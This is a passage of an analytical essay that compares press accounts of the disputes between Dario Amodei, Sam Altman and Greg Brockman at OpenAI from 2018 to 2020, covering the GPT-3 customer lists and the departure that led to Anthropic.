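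Both magazines report that Amodei pressed for the clause and Altman agreed at first. Both also report that Microsoft ended up with the power to block a merger or acquisition, and that Altman says he does not remember the dispute. But The New Yorker reports that when Amodei challenged him, Altman denied that the provision existed, while The Atlantic reports that he said Microsoft had insisted on its position, which amounts to admitting that the veto was there.

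The two accounts can both be true only if the denial came first. If Altman had already reported Microsoft's refusal, Amodei would have had little reason to be shocked in June. But Altman could have denied the provision, accepted that it existed once the colleague confirmed it, and then gone back to Microsoft, or claimed to. He had some time to do this, because OpenAI did not announce the deal until 22 July. This is only a guess, and it is also possible that someone remembers two conversations as one.

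Microsoft may well have refused. In June 2019, Scott wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Google, which owned the laboratory DeepMind, was an obvious candidate to get close to AGI first, so Amodei's exception would have meant asking Microsoft to let OpenAI join the company Microsoft was trying to catch.

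Altman could have foreseen that answer and decided not to ask. In February 2021, while negotiating Microsoft's next investment, he wrote that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". The remark fits Amodei's picture of him as someone who conceded easily, though it concerned a different deal and came after Amodei had left.

GeekWire's account of the exhibits includes no request by Altman for an exception. This is weak evidence that he never made one, because the latest documents are a partial selection by Musk's side to support its claims. Proof that Altman fought for the charter would have helped OpenAI, so Musk's lawyers had no reason to file it. Microsoft's negotiators would know whether he asked, and their emails from spring and summer 2019 would be better evidence than Altman's or Amodei's memory.

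### What became of the clause

OpenAI continued to cite the clause after the deal. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause alongside the cap on profits as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In June 2025 Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." OpenAI kept competing, although Farrow and Marantz, in a passage thezvi quotes, observed that under the charter this was arguably the moment to stop and start working with others.

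In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. His argument also counts against the merge-and-assist clause. If the leading laboratory absorbed its closest rival, the race would ease, but one organisation would hold more of the power that OpenAI's founders feared when they wrote of an AGI dictatorship.

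## Greg Brockman, the language models and the accusation of plotting, 2018–2020

According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, Amodei came to see Altman as a two-faced manipulator. In 2023 Sutskever made a similar charge, that Altman set his executives against one another. The quarrels of 2018 to 2020 are a good test of that charge because most of OpenAI's leaders took part in them. If Altman was manipulating people, he must have encouraged the quarrels on purpose or told colleagues different things for his own benefit. But a manager who dislikes conflict can also give contradictory assurances, by agreeing with whoever is in the room. These people might also have fought under any chief executive.

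### Who could work on GPT

Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, laid the groundwork for its GPT language models. The first, released in June 2018, learned to predict the next word in a large body of text and then needed only a little more training to do other language tasks. Amodei soon concluded that bigger versions might lead to AGI, so whoever worked on the project would be close to the most important research in the company.

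Brockman wanted to join the language model project, but Dario Amodei, then research director, did not want him involved at all, according to Hagey's account in To Vima. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario to let him join. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman he could not work on it. When Altman pressed her for a compromise, she said she would rather give up leading the project than let Brockman join. Altman urged her to stay and promised to look for another solution.

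Dario Amodei then took the argument to a staff meeting. He listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. Hagey does not date the dispute, but it must fall between Daniela's arrival in 2018 and Dario's promotion in late 2019.

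The New York Times profiled Amodei in November 2026, though he declined an interview. According to APPSO's summary in *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), two people familiar with the matter recalled that Amodei repeatedly told Altman he would leave unless Brockman was kept off the work. He had reason to think the threat would succeed, because talk of resignations had helped end the countries plan in December 2017, and a few weeks later Altman had persuaded him to stay with a promise about Brockman and Sutskever. Someone who spoke with Amodei in those years told Roose that there was a new crisis every day, and that Altman would do something else crazy within 24 hours unless Amodei threw a fit.

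If Altman refused Brockman, he would offend one of the two men who, under their private pact, could ask him to resign, but if he refused Amodei, he might lose his research director and one of the two heads of the language project in the same week. The easiest course was to put off a decision, which he did until Amodei forced one in front of the staff. That fits a manager avoiding conflict better than it fits the charge of duplicity, because Altman argued Brockman's case openly to both Amodeis, who did not want to hear it. Hagey does not report that Altman privately told the siblings he agreed with them, or that he told Brockman they were the only obstacle, either of which would make the charge stronger.

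Lobbying for Brockman did not break the promise of early 2018 either, at least if Brockman was to join the project without running it. But Radford and Daniela might have found it hard to overrule him, whatever his title on the project, because he was a founder and could help remove the chief executive.

Amodei did the most to draw a colleague into the fight. Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman was a private preference, and Amodei used it against Brockman in front of the staff, apparently without asking Radford. Amodei may have had good reasons to distrust Brockman, who had drawn up the layoff list and promoted a plan to sell AGI to nuclear powers. But Amodei was also research director, his sister was joint head of the project, and together they were deciding which founders could take part in the company's most promising work. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion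 Rivalry* says Altman and Amodei quarrelled over how fast to move and who should be in charge. As far as anyone has reported, the GPT dispute was only about who should be in charge.

### Credit and a seat beside Obama

Amodei's profile rose as his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he often felt that others got the credit. He told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, because Amodei had contributed more to it than Brockman had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, Brockman said that he and Altman were going to see former president Barack Obama. Amodei was angry that they had left him out.

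These complaints are petty compared with an arms race, but they were not only about vanity. Outsiders, recruits and governments come to associate OpenAI with whoever meets former presidents and explains the charter in public. Amodei thought that what people heard about AI mattered a great deal, and he had argued with Brockman about this in 2016. Still, he seems to have objected to not being at the Obama meeting himself, and Hagey does not report that he feared what the other two would say there.

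These stories make sense without any manipulation by Altman. He could have left Amodei out because Brockman was a founder, or because he did not think to include him. No one describes Altman playing Amodei and Brockman off against each other for credit. The slights fit a contest for status in which Amodei competed eagerly.

### Achiam's objection

In December 2018, researcher Joshua Achiam warned Altman against making Amodei the company's chief ethics officer. Achiam thought that people with different views should share ethical oversight, preferably with outside experts, according to APPSO's summary of the Times profile. Otherwise Amodei, as head of research, would both write the rules and judge whether he had followed them.

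Amodei took it badly. People familiar with the matter recalled a heated face-to-face argument, apparently between him and Achiam, in which Amodei raised his voice and insisted that nobody was better suited to the post than he. APPSO treats the episode as a rejection of Amodei. It also reports that after a quarrel he sometimes went to the office library alone and watched YouTube videos until he calmed down.

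Achiam's criticism is awkward for Amodei's defenders because he also worked on safety. He joined OpenAI in 2017 as a 25-year-old intern and became a safety researcher, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). In 2018 he told Musk to his face that rushing to AGI would sacrifice safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues then gave him a golden donkey trophy, which the article's headline credits to a founder of Anthropic. He was evidently on good terms with at least one person in Amodei's circle and willing to annoy powerful people over safety.

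Achiam's later career gives some reason for caution. He stayed at OpenAI for almost nine years, became its chief futurist, and testified for the company in Musk's lawsuit two months before announcing his departure in July 2026. The quarrel was also almost eight years old when the Times reported it. But he raised his objection two years before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have been attacking a competitor.

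It was also a good objection. A research director who is also the ethics officer would propose training a risky model, assess its dangers and approve it. Even if he were scrupulous, nobody else would be in a position to catch his mistakes. The objection also partly applies to the veto over product releases that Amodei wanted for his safety team in 2020, since his teams were also building the models. Amodei complained that Altman had too much unchecked power over a dangerous technology, but Achiam's argument implies that making Amodei OpenAI's judge of ethics would have created a similar problem.

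Amodei reportedly answered that nobody was better suited. This does not address the objection, because a check on power has to work even when the person holding that power is wrong or has been replaced. His answer might still have been true, and in 2018 few people at any company had thought as hard about the risks.

### The promotion of November 2019

In 2019 Amodei, who was reportedly thinking of moving to DeepMind, asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed and announced the promotion to the board in a November email. Amodei would report directly to Altman and get the same treatment in public relations as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when others wanted to bet on them.

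The email is the best evidence from this period, since Altman wrote it at the time and Hagey quotes from it. It shows that the quarrel over credit was serious enough for Altman to promise equal publicity in a message to his directors. It also put in writing that Amodei would report directly to Altman, and so not to Brockman or Sutskever, which was part of what Amodei had wanted since early 2018.

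The promise's implications for Amodei are less certain, because Altman was describing it in his own words and Amodei might have put it differently. Still, nobody asks for a promise like that without having had complaints. Amodei controlled much of OpenAI's research, and if he told people that a colleague's project was worthless, it could lose staff and computing time. Hagey does not identify the projects, but Amodei may have been right about some of them, since scaling language models did turn out to be the better choice.

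The bargain was sensible management, though it lasted only a few months. Altman gave Amodei rank and recognition, asked him to stop disparaging his colleagues' work, and told the board about both. It is hard to read the email as a plot to set people against one another.

### The accusation of plotting

Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of working against him. Daniela fetched the executive he had named as his source, who denied it. Four versions of the meeting are public. The New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduced contains three, from Amodei's notes, a person briefed on the exchange and Altman himself, and Hagey gave the fourth.

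| Account | What Altman accused them of | His source | The executive's answer | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's notes | Plotting a coup | A senior executive, "good authority" | She had said nothing of the kind | Daniela "lost it" before she fetched the executive |
| Person briefed on the exchange | Not quoted | Not quoted | Not quoted | Altman: "I didn't even say that." Daniela: "You just said that." |
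| Hagey, Wall Street Journal | Encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him | Another top executive | She had no idea what he was talking about | Altman denied having said it, and the siblings shouted at him |
| Altman | Only "political behavior" | Not quoted | Not quoted | "Not quite his recollection", in the magazine's paraphrase |

The notes and Hagey's account agree that the executive denied being the source, which is the most important point. Hagey and the person briefed on the exchange agree that Altman then took back what he had said. In his reply, as the magazine printed it, Altman disputes how serious the accusation was and does not mention the executive.

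eWeek described the Journal's article as new on 30 March 2026, a week before The New Yorker published, so Hagey did not take the story from the magazine. Both accounts could still come from the same people. Only four people were in the room by the end, including both Amodeis, and anyone "briefed" on the exchange presumably heard about it from one of the four. The two articles therefore support each other less than accounts from two separate witnesses would.

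The notes are first-hand evidence of this episode, as they could not be of a board vote, because Amodei was present. He wrote that his own sister lost her temper, a detail that someone trying to improve the story would leave out. But he was also one of the accused, so he had strong reason to remember the accusation as outrageous.

#### When it happened

The New Yorker places the meeting "months" after the dispute over the Microsoft deal in June 2019. The Journal's account places it a few months after the email of November 2019, and Hagey describes it before turning to the state of the executive team "by March 2020". The meeting took place in the office, and San Francisco ordered residents to stay at home from 17 March, so it most likely happened between January and the middle of March 2020.

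#### A coup or political behaviour

Altman's version may differ less from the others than it seems to. In the New Yorker passage, "coup" is outside the quotation marks, so it could be the reporters' summary rather than a word Altman used or even one Amodei wrote. In Hagey's milder and more specific version, the siblings were supposedly encouraging colleagues to complain to the board. A chief executive could easily call that political behaviour, and the people he was accusing could just as easily hear a charge of plotting to remove him.

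If that was the accusation, it was an odd objection at a company built like OpenAI. Part of the board's job was to dismiss a chief executive it could not trust, and it could not do that unless employees told it what was going on. An organized campaign of complaints, however, could have misled the board. If two executives with a relative on the board had asked colleagues to write in, and the directors had then received ten critical letters in a month, they would have thought they had ten separate warnings when they had perhaps two. In that case, both Altman and the board would have had a fair grievance.

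No published evidence supports the accusation. The Amodeis denied it on the spot, and neither Hagey nor The New Yorker cited a colleague who said that either of them had asked for negative feedback. Still, Altman had grounds for suspicion. According to 龙, by 2020 the siblings were building an inner circle inside OpenAI, with private Slack channels and safety jargon that outsiders could not follow. Colleagues called Amodei's group "the pandas", after the panda suit he wore to Daniela's costume wedding. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei often announced that the company must do something because it was morally right. He used "because of safety" as a shortcut to winning any argument, which infuriated the teams that did not work on safety.

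Some of Anthropic's investors, who stand to gain from Amodei's success, describe him in terms similar to those used by people who stayed at OpenAI. Weinberg, in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, reported that his leadership style frustrates some of them. According to 凤凰网's translation of the article, he seldom listens to anyone outside his core circle, and one investor thought him more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The investors' accounts support the OpenAI complaints about his manner, but not the accusation that he was plotting.

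#### The executive who denied it

The executive's denial has several possible explanations. She may never have said anything about the Amodeis, in which case Altman invented his source. She may have said something vaguer, for example that the siblings were unhappy with him and talking to people, which Altman treated as "good authority" for a plot. Or she may have told him what he claimed and then denied it because she was facing two furious colleagues and her boss.

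Only the first possibility would be deliberate manipulation of the kind Amodei suspected. Naming a false informant would have made the accusation more credible and given the siblings a reason to distrust the executive. But it would have been a very clumsy scheme, since she was close enough for Daniela to fetch her. If Altman exaggerated a loose remark, he was careless with a serious charge, perhaps to avoid saying that the suspicion was his own. If the executive changed her story, Altman had told the truth about where he heard the accusation.

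Altman's next remark, "I didn't even say that", is harder to explain away. Hagey writes that Altman had told the siblings he heard the accusation from the executive, and then denied having said so. If that is accurate, he denied something he had said to the same two people minutes earlier. He can hardly have denied naming the executive, because Daniela knew whom to fetch. He could have been denying that he had used a word such as "coup", which would match what he told The New Yorker six years later, but that doesn't fit Hagey's wording.

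The Microsoft dispute is similar. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that a provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. In both cases the denial was easy to disprove and brought Altman no lasting benefit. It seems more likely that he was trying to get out of an unpleasant moment than carrying out a plan. If the Amodeis' accounts are accurate, he was still dishonest, and an executive who says whatever will end the conversation is hard to trust with a safety promise. But both stories come largely from Amodei's side, and he was collecting examples of such dishonesty.

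The executive could settle much of this, because she was neither the accuser nor one of the accused, although she worked for Altman. Neither article names her.

### The peer reviews of March 2020

By March 2020 OpenAI's executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Many companies use such reviews in calmer times, so that a manager can learn from several people how someone works. At OpenAI, the request gave each executive an occasion to put the quarrel in writing.

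Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela Amodei, accusing her of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her own way. He had recruited her to OpenAI, and she had since kept him off the GPT project. He showed the review to Altman before submitting it, and Altman called it "tough but fair". Daniela replied with a long point-by-point rebuttal. The fight became so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw the review from her file.

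Brockman's charge resembles Achiam's worry about Dario, that the Amodeis wanted to set the rules as well as compete under them. It deserves less weight coming from Brockman, because he had lost out under those rules. Hagey does not say which processes he meant. If they included the checks for information hazards that Dario had pressed for since 2018, Brockman was treating what the Amodeis considered basic caution as an abuse of power. If he meant the procedures for deciding who could join a project, he had a stronger case.

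Altman's part is open to the same doubt as his conduct in the conference room. He had accused Daniela of disloyalty, probably within the previous three months, and he now approved Brockman's attack on her before she had seen it. This fits the charge that he set people against each other better than anything else in the episode. As her chief executive, he could have told Brockman to cut the accusation of abuse, or raised it with her himself, but he let Brockman deliver the criticism. However, Brockman had asked for his opinion, and Altman may simply have agreed with what he read. He may also have let Brockman say it to avoid another shouting match with Daniela.

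Hagey does not report what Altman told Daniela about the review, which would help to decide between these explanations. If he told her that Brockman had gone too far, after telling Brockman the review was fair, he was deceiving at least one of them, but if he told her that he agreed with it, he was being candid, even if she did not want to hear it.

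## The GPT-3 customer list and the departure of December 2020

In June 2020, about three months after its executives reviewed one another, OpenAI began letting outside customers try GPT-3. Amodei had led the project. OpenAI gave him 50 to 60 per cent of its computing power, according to Big Technology, a newsletter that interviewed him in 2025, and spent tens of millions of dollars on a model about a hundred times the scale of GPT-2. But he did not control when OpenAI released its models or how it deployed them. He told the newsletter that these were "not things that you control just by training the models".

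### Two lists of customers

Customers used GPT-3 through an API, sending text to the model on OpenAI's computers and getting text back. Because OpenAI did not give out copies of the model, it could turn a customer away or cut one off later. During the private test, it was supposed to admit only customers it had approved.

Approval mattered because OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 to refuse harmful requests, as companies now train chatbots to. If a customer asked for a hundred fake product reviews, the model would try to write them. Suppose reviewers ask 60 applicants what they want to build, approve 40, and reject the rest, including a firm that wants to flood social networks with political posts. The reviewers then know who has the model and why. If another 25 customers get access through a friend at the company, nobody has asked what they want to build, and a safety researcher who checks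 the reviewers' list will think the test is smaller and safer than it is.

Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved. Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned, according to 龙's account of Roose's article in The Atlantic. 量子位 adds that Amodei suspected management of bypassing the review process to speed up the commercial business.

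The two lists could differ for innocent reasons. Customers may have joined the test after the first list was made. The shorter list might have covered only customers who already had access, and the longer one everyone who had been promised it. Altman might also have forwarded whatever the product staff gave him. Neither Chinese account gives the dates of the lists or the wording of Amodei's question, which would rule out some of these explanations. The accounts also don't name the extra customers or report a reply from Altman.

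Whether the extra customers had gone through review matters more for safety than whether Altman was honest about them. The review process had failed if they skipped it, even if Altman didn't know they had. If they had passed review, the process was working, and Amodei's complaint was only that Altman had given him an incomplete answer.

龙's account of The Atlantic gives the customer list as the first example of what Amodei recorded when he believed Altman had misled him, so it may well appear in the notes. If it does, he kept taking notes for more than two years after the countries plan.

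OpenAI had not finished training GPT-3 when it announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, so 量子位 cannot be right to put the customer list before the investment. When Amodei compared the two lists, he already believed that Altman had lied to him about Microsoft's veto. Someone with that history would suspect deceit more quickly than a newcomer, who might have asked for an updated list.

In 2020 Altman also met the rapper Kanye West and proposed letting him join the private test. West had just posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award. Clark, the policy director, thought the proposal too risky and stopped it. The video dates from September, so the proposal probably came about three months before Amodei left.

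The West proposal was a much smaller matter than the countries plan, though IBTimes UK put both in its headline. Altman made the proposal where Clark could object, Clark objected, and West did not get access. That is roughly how a safety control should work, and it counts slightly against the idea that Altman routinely bypassed the reviewers when adding customers. The proposal does suggest that Altman chose testers with publicity or influential friends in mind, while Clark was thinking about what might go wrong.

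### From DeepMind to a company of their own

Amodei had been thinking of leaving since at least 2019. That year he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it, according to 量子位. He considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who led the research on scaling laws at OpenAI, suggested that he instead take everyone who cared about safety and start a company.

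Scaling laws describe how a model improves, quite predictably, with more parameters, training data and computing power. These laws made Kaplan's suggestion more practical than it sounds. If progress depends mostly on scale, a new company needs money and people who know how to train very large models, not a secret method. Amodei's group had just trained the largest language model at OpenAI. "We could see the path to the models getting good," Clark told Big Technology. Amodei later told investors that Anthropic could build leading models for a tenth of the usual cost.

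DeepMind would have been an odd place to escape commercial pressure, since Google owned it. Amodei may have trusted DeepMind's leaders more than he trusted Altman. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was an early investor in Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's translation of an article in The Information.

Amodei did not act on Kaplan's idea at once. He accepted a promotion in November 2019 and stayed to see GPT-3 released. During 2020 he brought together six other future founders, and the group set up a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. There they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money, how many graphics processors they would need and what to call the company.

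Earlier that year Altman had accused Dario and Daniela of plotting against him. The channel proves that by the later part of 2020 they were organising behind his back, though to leave the company, not to remove him. Neither Chinese account dates the channel early enough to support his accusation. The accusation, and the shouting match that followed, may have helped persuade them to make plans.

### The terms for staying

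In late 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey's account in To Vima, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Roose reports that Amodei also required a veto over new products for the safety team he led, and that OpenAI refused.

A veto would have let Amodei keep the next GPT model from customers even if Altman wanted to sell it. Reporting to the board would have made him roughly Altman's equal and left part-time directors to settle their disputes. One of those directors, Karnofsky, was Amodei's brother-in-law. Because Brockman was a founder who worked closely with Altman, Amodei was in effect asking Altman to choose between Brockman and him.

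No chief executive would readily have agreed to all of this. According to 龙, Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped that asking for it would push him into a compromise. The veto was therefore partly an opening bid, and Amodei may have asked for more power than he needed to stay. The demand to report to the board looks more like his real minimum, because Hagey's sources remember him saying he would accept nothing less.

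Amodei also wrote his memo on "market" and "public-good" companies, with its 75/25 split, in his final weeks at OpenAI. Big Technology mentions it as one of the long documents that some colleagues found inspiring and others considered heavy-handed, a way of staking out a position. By the time he wrote it, he had probably given up on changing OpenAI. The memo makes more sense as a plan for the company he was about to start, with a quarter set aside for business.

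### The negotiations the founders called a divorce

When it became clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, the group hired lawyers. Daniela led the negotiations, which the founders called "The Divorce". California law does not let employers stop staff from leaving to start a competitor, so OpenAI had little power to keep them. The two sides bargained instead over other employees, documents and what each could say about the other.

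They agreed that the departing group would have a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI staff it wanted, and would then recruit no one from the company for a year. The group could take some internal research documents. Both sides also signed an agreement not to disparage each other in public.

The recruitment terms limited the damage to OpenAI, which might otherwise have lost a researcher or two every month through 2021 while trying to build the next model. The founders got their first employees quickly and without a legal fight. The agreement on documents is more surprising, since OpenAI was using its own research to help a future rival. OpenAI may have agreed to it in exchange for the year without poaching, or may not yet have seen the group, which planned a laboratory of about 50 people, as a serious rival.

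Altman opened an all-staff video meeting in December 2020 with research news, as usual, then handed over to Amodei, who said calmly that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. The chat filled with exclamation marks and shocked emojis. People wanted to know who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Clark typed "I love you all", and then the screens of all seven went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

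It was a cold way to part with people who had built OpenAI's best-known model. But companies often cut off access the day employees leave for a competitor, and OpenAI had already negotiated the terms and knew what to expect.

A few hours later the seven met by video and raised their glasses. They had no work computers, processors, data or settled name. They had wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to tame one, but someone else owned the web address. Clark showed Big Technology an early list of names that also included Aligned AI, Sponge, Sloth and Anthropic. The web address for Anthropic was available.

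### Seven founders and about thirteen leavers

Accounts differ on how many people left. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) counts the two siblings and five co-founders. The Information gives the same number, as do both Chinese accounts of Roose's article. Big Technology names four people and adds "a handful of others". Hagey writes that Dario, Daniela and "nearly a dozen other employees" had left, which would make about thirteen.

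These figures are compatible if they count different groups. Seven founders resigned at the December meeting. Hagey's total is from some weeks after Amodei wrote his memo, so it probably includes people who followed the founders while recruitment was open. Anthropic had 15 to 20 employees in its early days. If about thirteen of them had come from OpenAI, the rest would have been outside recruits or later arrivals.

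The number of people who left affects how to understand the split. Seven people could be one man's inner circle. If another six or so left the leading language-model company within weeks, that suggests discontent extended somewhat beyond the founders, although they may have left for the new company's prospects rather than because of a quarrel.

### What the two sides told the public

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on its website on 29 December 2020, thanking him for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them. The announcement did not mention that the two sides had been negotiating through lawyers, or that Amodei had demanded a different boss.

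Amodei later gave more pointed explanations for leaving. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling AI. He said he had helped turn GPT-3 into a product himself, and that the disagreement was over how to do it. In 2025 he told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy, and that anyone working for a person "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person" was "just contributing to something bad".

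He did not name Altman in that passage. OpenAI's spokesperson replied just as indirectly that the benefits of AI should not be reserved for people who call it "too risky for anyone but themselves" to build. Each side was plainly talking about the other. If the 2020 agreement was still in force, it may explain why they only hinted, but company lawyers might have advised the same caution without it.

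The agreement probably also affected which reasons the public heard in the early years. Amodei could say, without criticising anyone, that he wanted to do more safety research, but he could hardly say that Altman had lied to him about a contract. OpenAI could wish the founders luck but could not easily say in public that they had tried to take over. Both sides had reason to leave out the most personal explanations, which left safety as the easiest one to give. The founders' early silence about Altman's honesty is therefore not good evidence that it mattered little to them, and OpenAI's silence about a struggle for control does not mean that there was none.

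As 龙 describes it, the agreement covered only what people said in public. According to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, the Amodeis spoke much more freely in private, calling Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Nolan took the phrases from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own memory or perception, fits the two confrontations. By the Amodeis' account, Altman denied a contract provision in one, which Amodei then read aloud, and in the other he denied a remark he had made minutes earlier. But Nolan places the criticism after the siblings had left, when they had a new company to justify.

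### Four possible motives

Amodei could have left over distrust of Altman, disagreement about safety, opposition to commercial pressure or a contest for control. Each of these motives, on its own, would have led him to ask for different things in the final talks.

| Main motive | Terms he would have wanted |
|---|---|
| Distrust of Altman | A superior other than Altman, and promises that someone else could enforce |
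| Disagreement over safety | A way to delay risky releases, whoever controlled it |
| Opposition to commercial pressure | Limits on products, sales or investors' rights |
| A contest for control | More authority for himself and less for his rivals |

#### Distrust of Altman

The demand to report to the board is the best evidence that Amodei distrusted Altman, especially compared with his two earlier agreements. In early 2018 he stayed at OpenAI because Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. In November 2019 he was willing to report to Altman, who put the terms in an email to the board. A year later he refused to work under Altman. He had worried about safety and disliked Brockman's plans throughout those three years, so neither can fully explain why his terms changed.

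GPT-3 also convinced Amodei's group that the technology would work. Clark told Big Technology that anyone who assumed a system would become as smart as a person could not help worrying about safety. The higher stakes might have made Amodei less willing to put up with a boss he had always doubted. But if he had trusted Altman, the obvious response to GPT-3 would have been to ask for more safety staff and stricter reviews.

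A person who often spoke to Anthropic's founders at the time told The Information that opposition to OpenAI, and above all to Altman, bound them together. This person described adults seriously telling one another that Altman would bring about the end of the world, and thought it had been a very productive rallying cry. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Roose as saying that countless former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. In VandeHei's reading, Amodei believes he must build AI before the reckless do, and it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman.

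Hao describes the same distrust in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book. She writes that Amodei was troubled by Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and by his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, so that they found out too late that he had misled them. Amodei thought this was immoral rather than ordinary Silicon Valley manoeuvring, and dangerous to humanity because of what OpenAI was building.

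Hao's book came out in 2025, before the New Yorker and Atlantic articles, so she did not take the point from them. She is critical of both camps and has no obvious reason to flatter Amodei. But she presumably learned what he thought from him or from people close to him, who may also have spoken to the other reporters. Her book is therefore good evidence of Amodei's opinion of Altman, but adds less evidence on whether that opinion was right.

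#### Disagreement over safety

Someone worried about safety would ask for a veto over releases. The veto also fits the concern about the customer list, since in both cases Amodei was trying to control who could use a model. He did not object to building bigger models, and he used more than half of OpenAI's computing power to train GPT-3. Hao describes his position as speeding up the development of AI while restraining its adoption. By that description, training GPT-3 as fast as possible was consistent with then arguing over each customer.

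Hao writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and his colleagues over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. She also thinks the two camps were much more alike than they admitted, because both treated AGI as more or less inevitable and believed they had the moral authority to keep control of it.

The veto Amodei wanted would have belonged to the team he led. If safety had been the only issue, he could have asked instead for an outside panel with power over releases, or a committee that included people who disagreed with him. When Achiam argued in 2018 for sharing ethical oversight, Amodei reportedly insisted that nobody was better suited to the job than he was. He may have thought that any panel Altman helped to choose would give way to Altman, which would again make distrust the issue. Still, no published account describes him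 proposing a veto that someone else would hold.

#### Opposition to commercial pressure

Amodei's 2019 email warning that business would override safety is the clearest sign that he feared commercial pressure. 龙 also reports that he resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI, which he thought betrayed the company's promise to work free of the need for financial returns. Hao describes a related grievance among people who feared catastrophe from AI. Many of them later felt that Altman had taken their work on scaling laws and training models with human feedback, which had begun as safety projects, and turned it into products that served the opposite purpose.

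Yet none of the reported terms would have cut OpenAI's revenue targets, limited its products in general or changed its contract with Microsoft. Amodei wanted to be able to stop a particular product if it was unsafe. In his memo he allotted a quarter of the ideal company to the market, and he told Fridman he had not opposed selling AI. When he and his colleagues founded Anthropic, they estimated that AGI would cost about $10 billion to build, ten times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. They could hardly have expected to raise that much from donors.

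OpenAI's spokesperson similarly told Big Technology in 2025 that the company's choices on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". That is a strong reply to the claim that the founders left because they thought selling AI was wrong, but a weaker one to the fear in Amodei's email that Altman would choose a sale over a safety measure when the two conflicted. Anthropic faces the same temptation, and its founders responded partly by giving the company an unusual structure.

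#### A contest for control

Amodei's three demands would have given him a veto, equal standing with Altman and victory over Brockman, his main rival. The people who thought he was after power had seen him pursue it before. Seven people who worked with him told The Information that, as head of safety, he kept trying to gain more control over the technology they were building. Big Technology reports that some at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a way to control the whole company. According to 量子位, managers suspected him of using safety to win decisions, and he suspected them of dropping any safety measure that got in the way of business.

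The refusal to work with Brockman is the hardest of the demands to defend on other grounds. Brockman had once wanted to sell AGI to rival governments, and Amodei could have argued that this was reason to keep him away from AGI. But by late 2020 the idea had been abandoned for almost three years, and the feud since then had been largely about who worked on which project and who got the credit. A veto and a line to the board would have protected safety even if Amodei had kept working with Brockman.

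It is harder to say why Amodei wanted control. Believing that AI could be catastrophic and that Altman was dishonest would have led him to seek as much power over releases as he could get, but so would simply wanting to be in charge. Knowing Altman's counter-offer would help distinguish these motives. If Amodei had turned down an independent safety board with real power, ambition would look like the stronger motive. Neither Hagey nor the accounts of Roose's article describe what Altman offered when he came to the house.

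When Amodei left, he gave up a vice-presidency and the use of more than half of OpenAI's computing power for a company that had no processors. He also became a chief executive who answered only to a board. Given what he gave up, he probably did not leave merely to gain more influence at OpenAI, where he already had a great deal, but he may still have wanted to run things himself.

A personal power struggle is a poor explanation for why the other founders left, since most of them would still be working under Amodei. Some may have hoped to become rich, although few people in 2020 would have predicted how rich. Clark gave Big Technology a more ordinary reason, saying they had spent half their time at OpenAI working and the other half trying to convince people of their views.

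## Ilya Sutskever's memos and the firing of 2023

Almost three years after Amodei left OpenAI, Sutskever tried to get Altman fired. In autumn 2023 he sent three fellow directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. Amodei had not wanted to work under Sutskever, but Sutskever's memos are the closest comparison with Amodei's notes. They are also easier to examine, because Sutskever testified about them in Musk's lawsuit.

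### How Sutskever put the memos together

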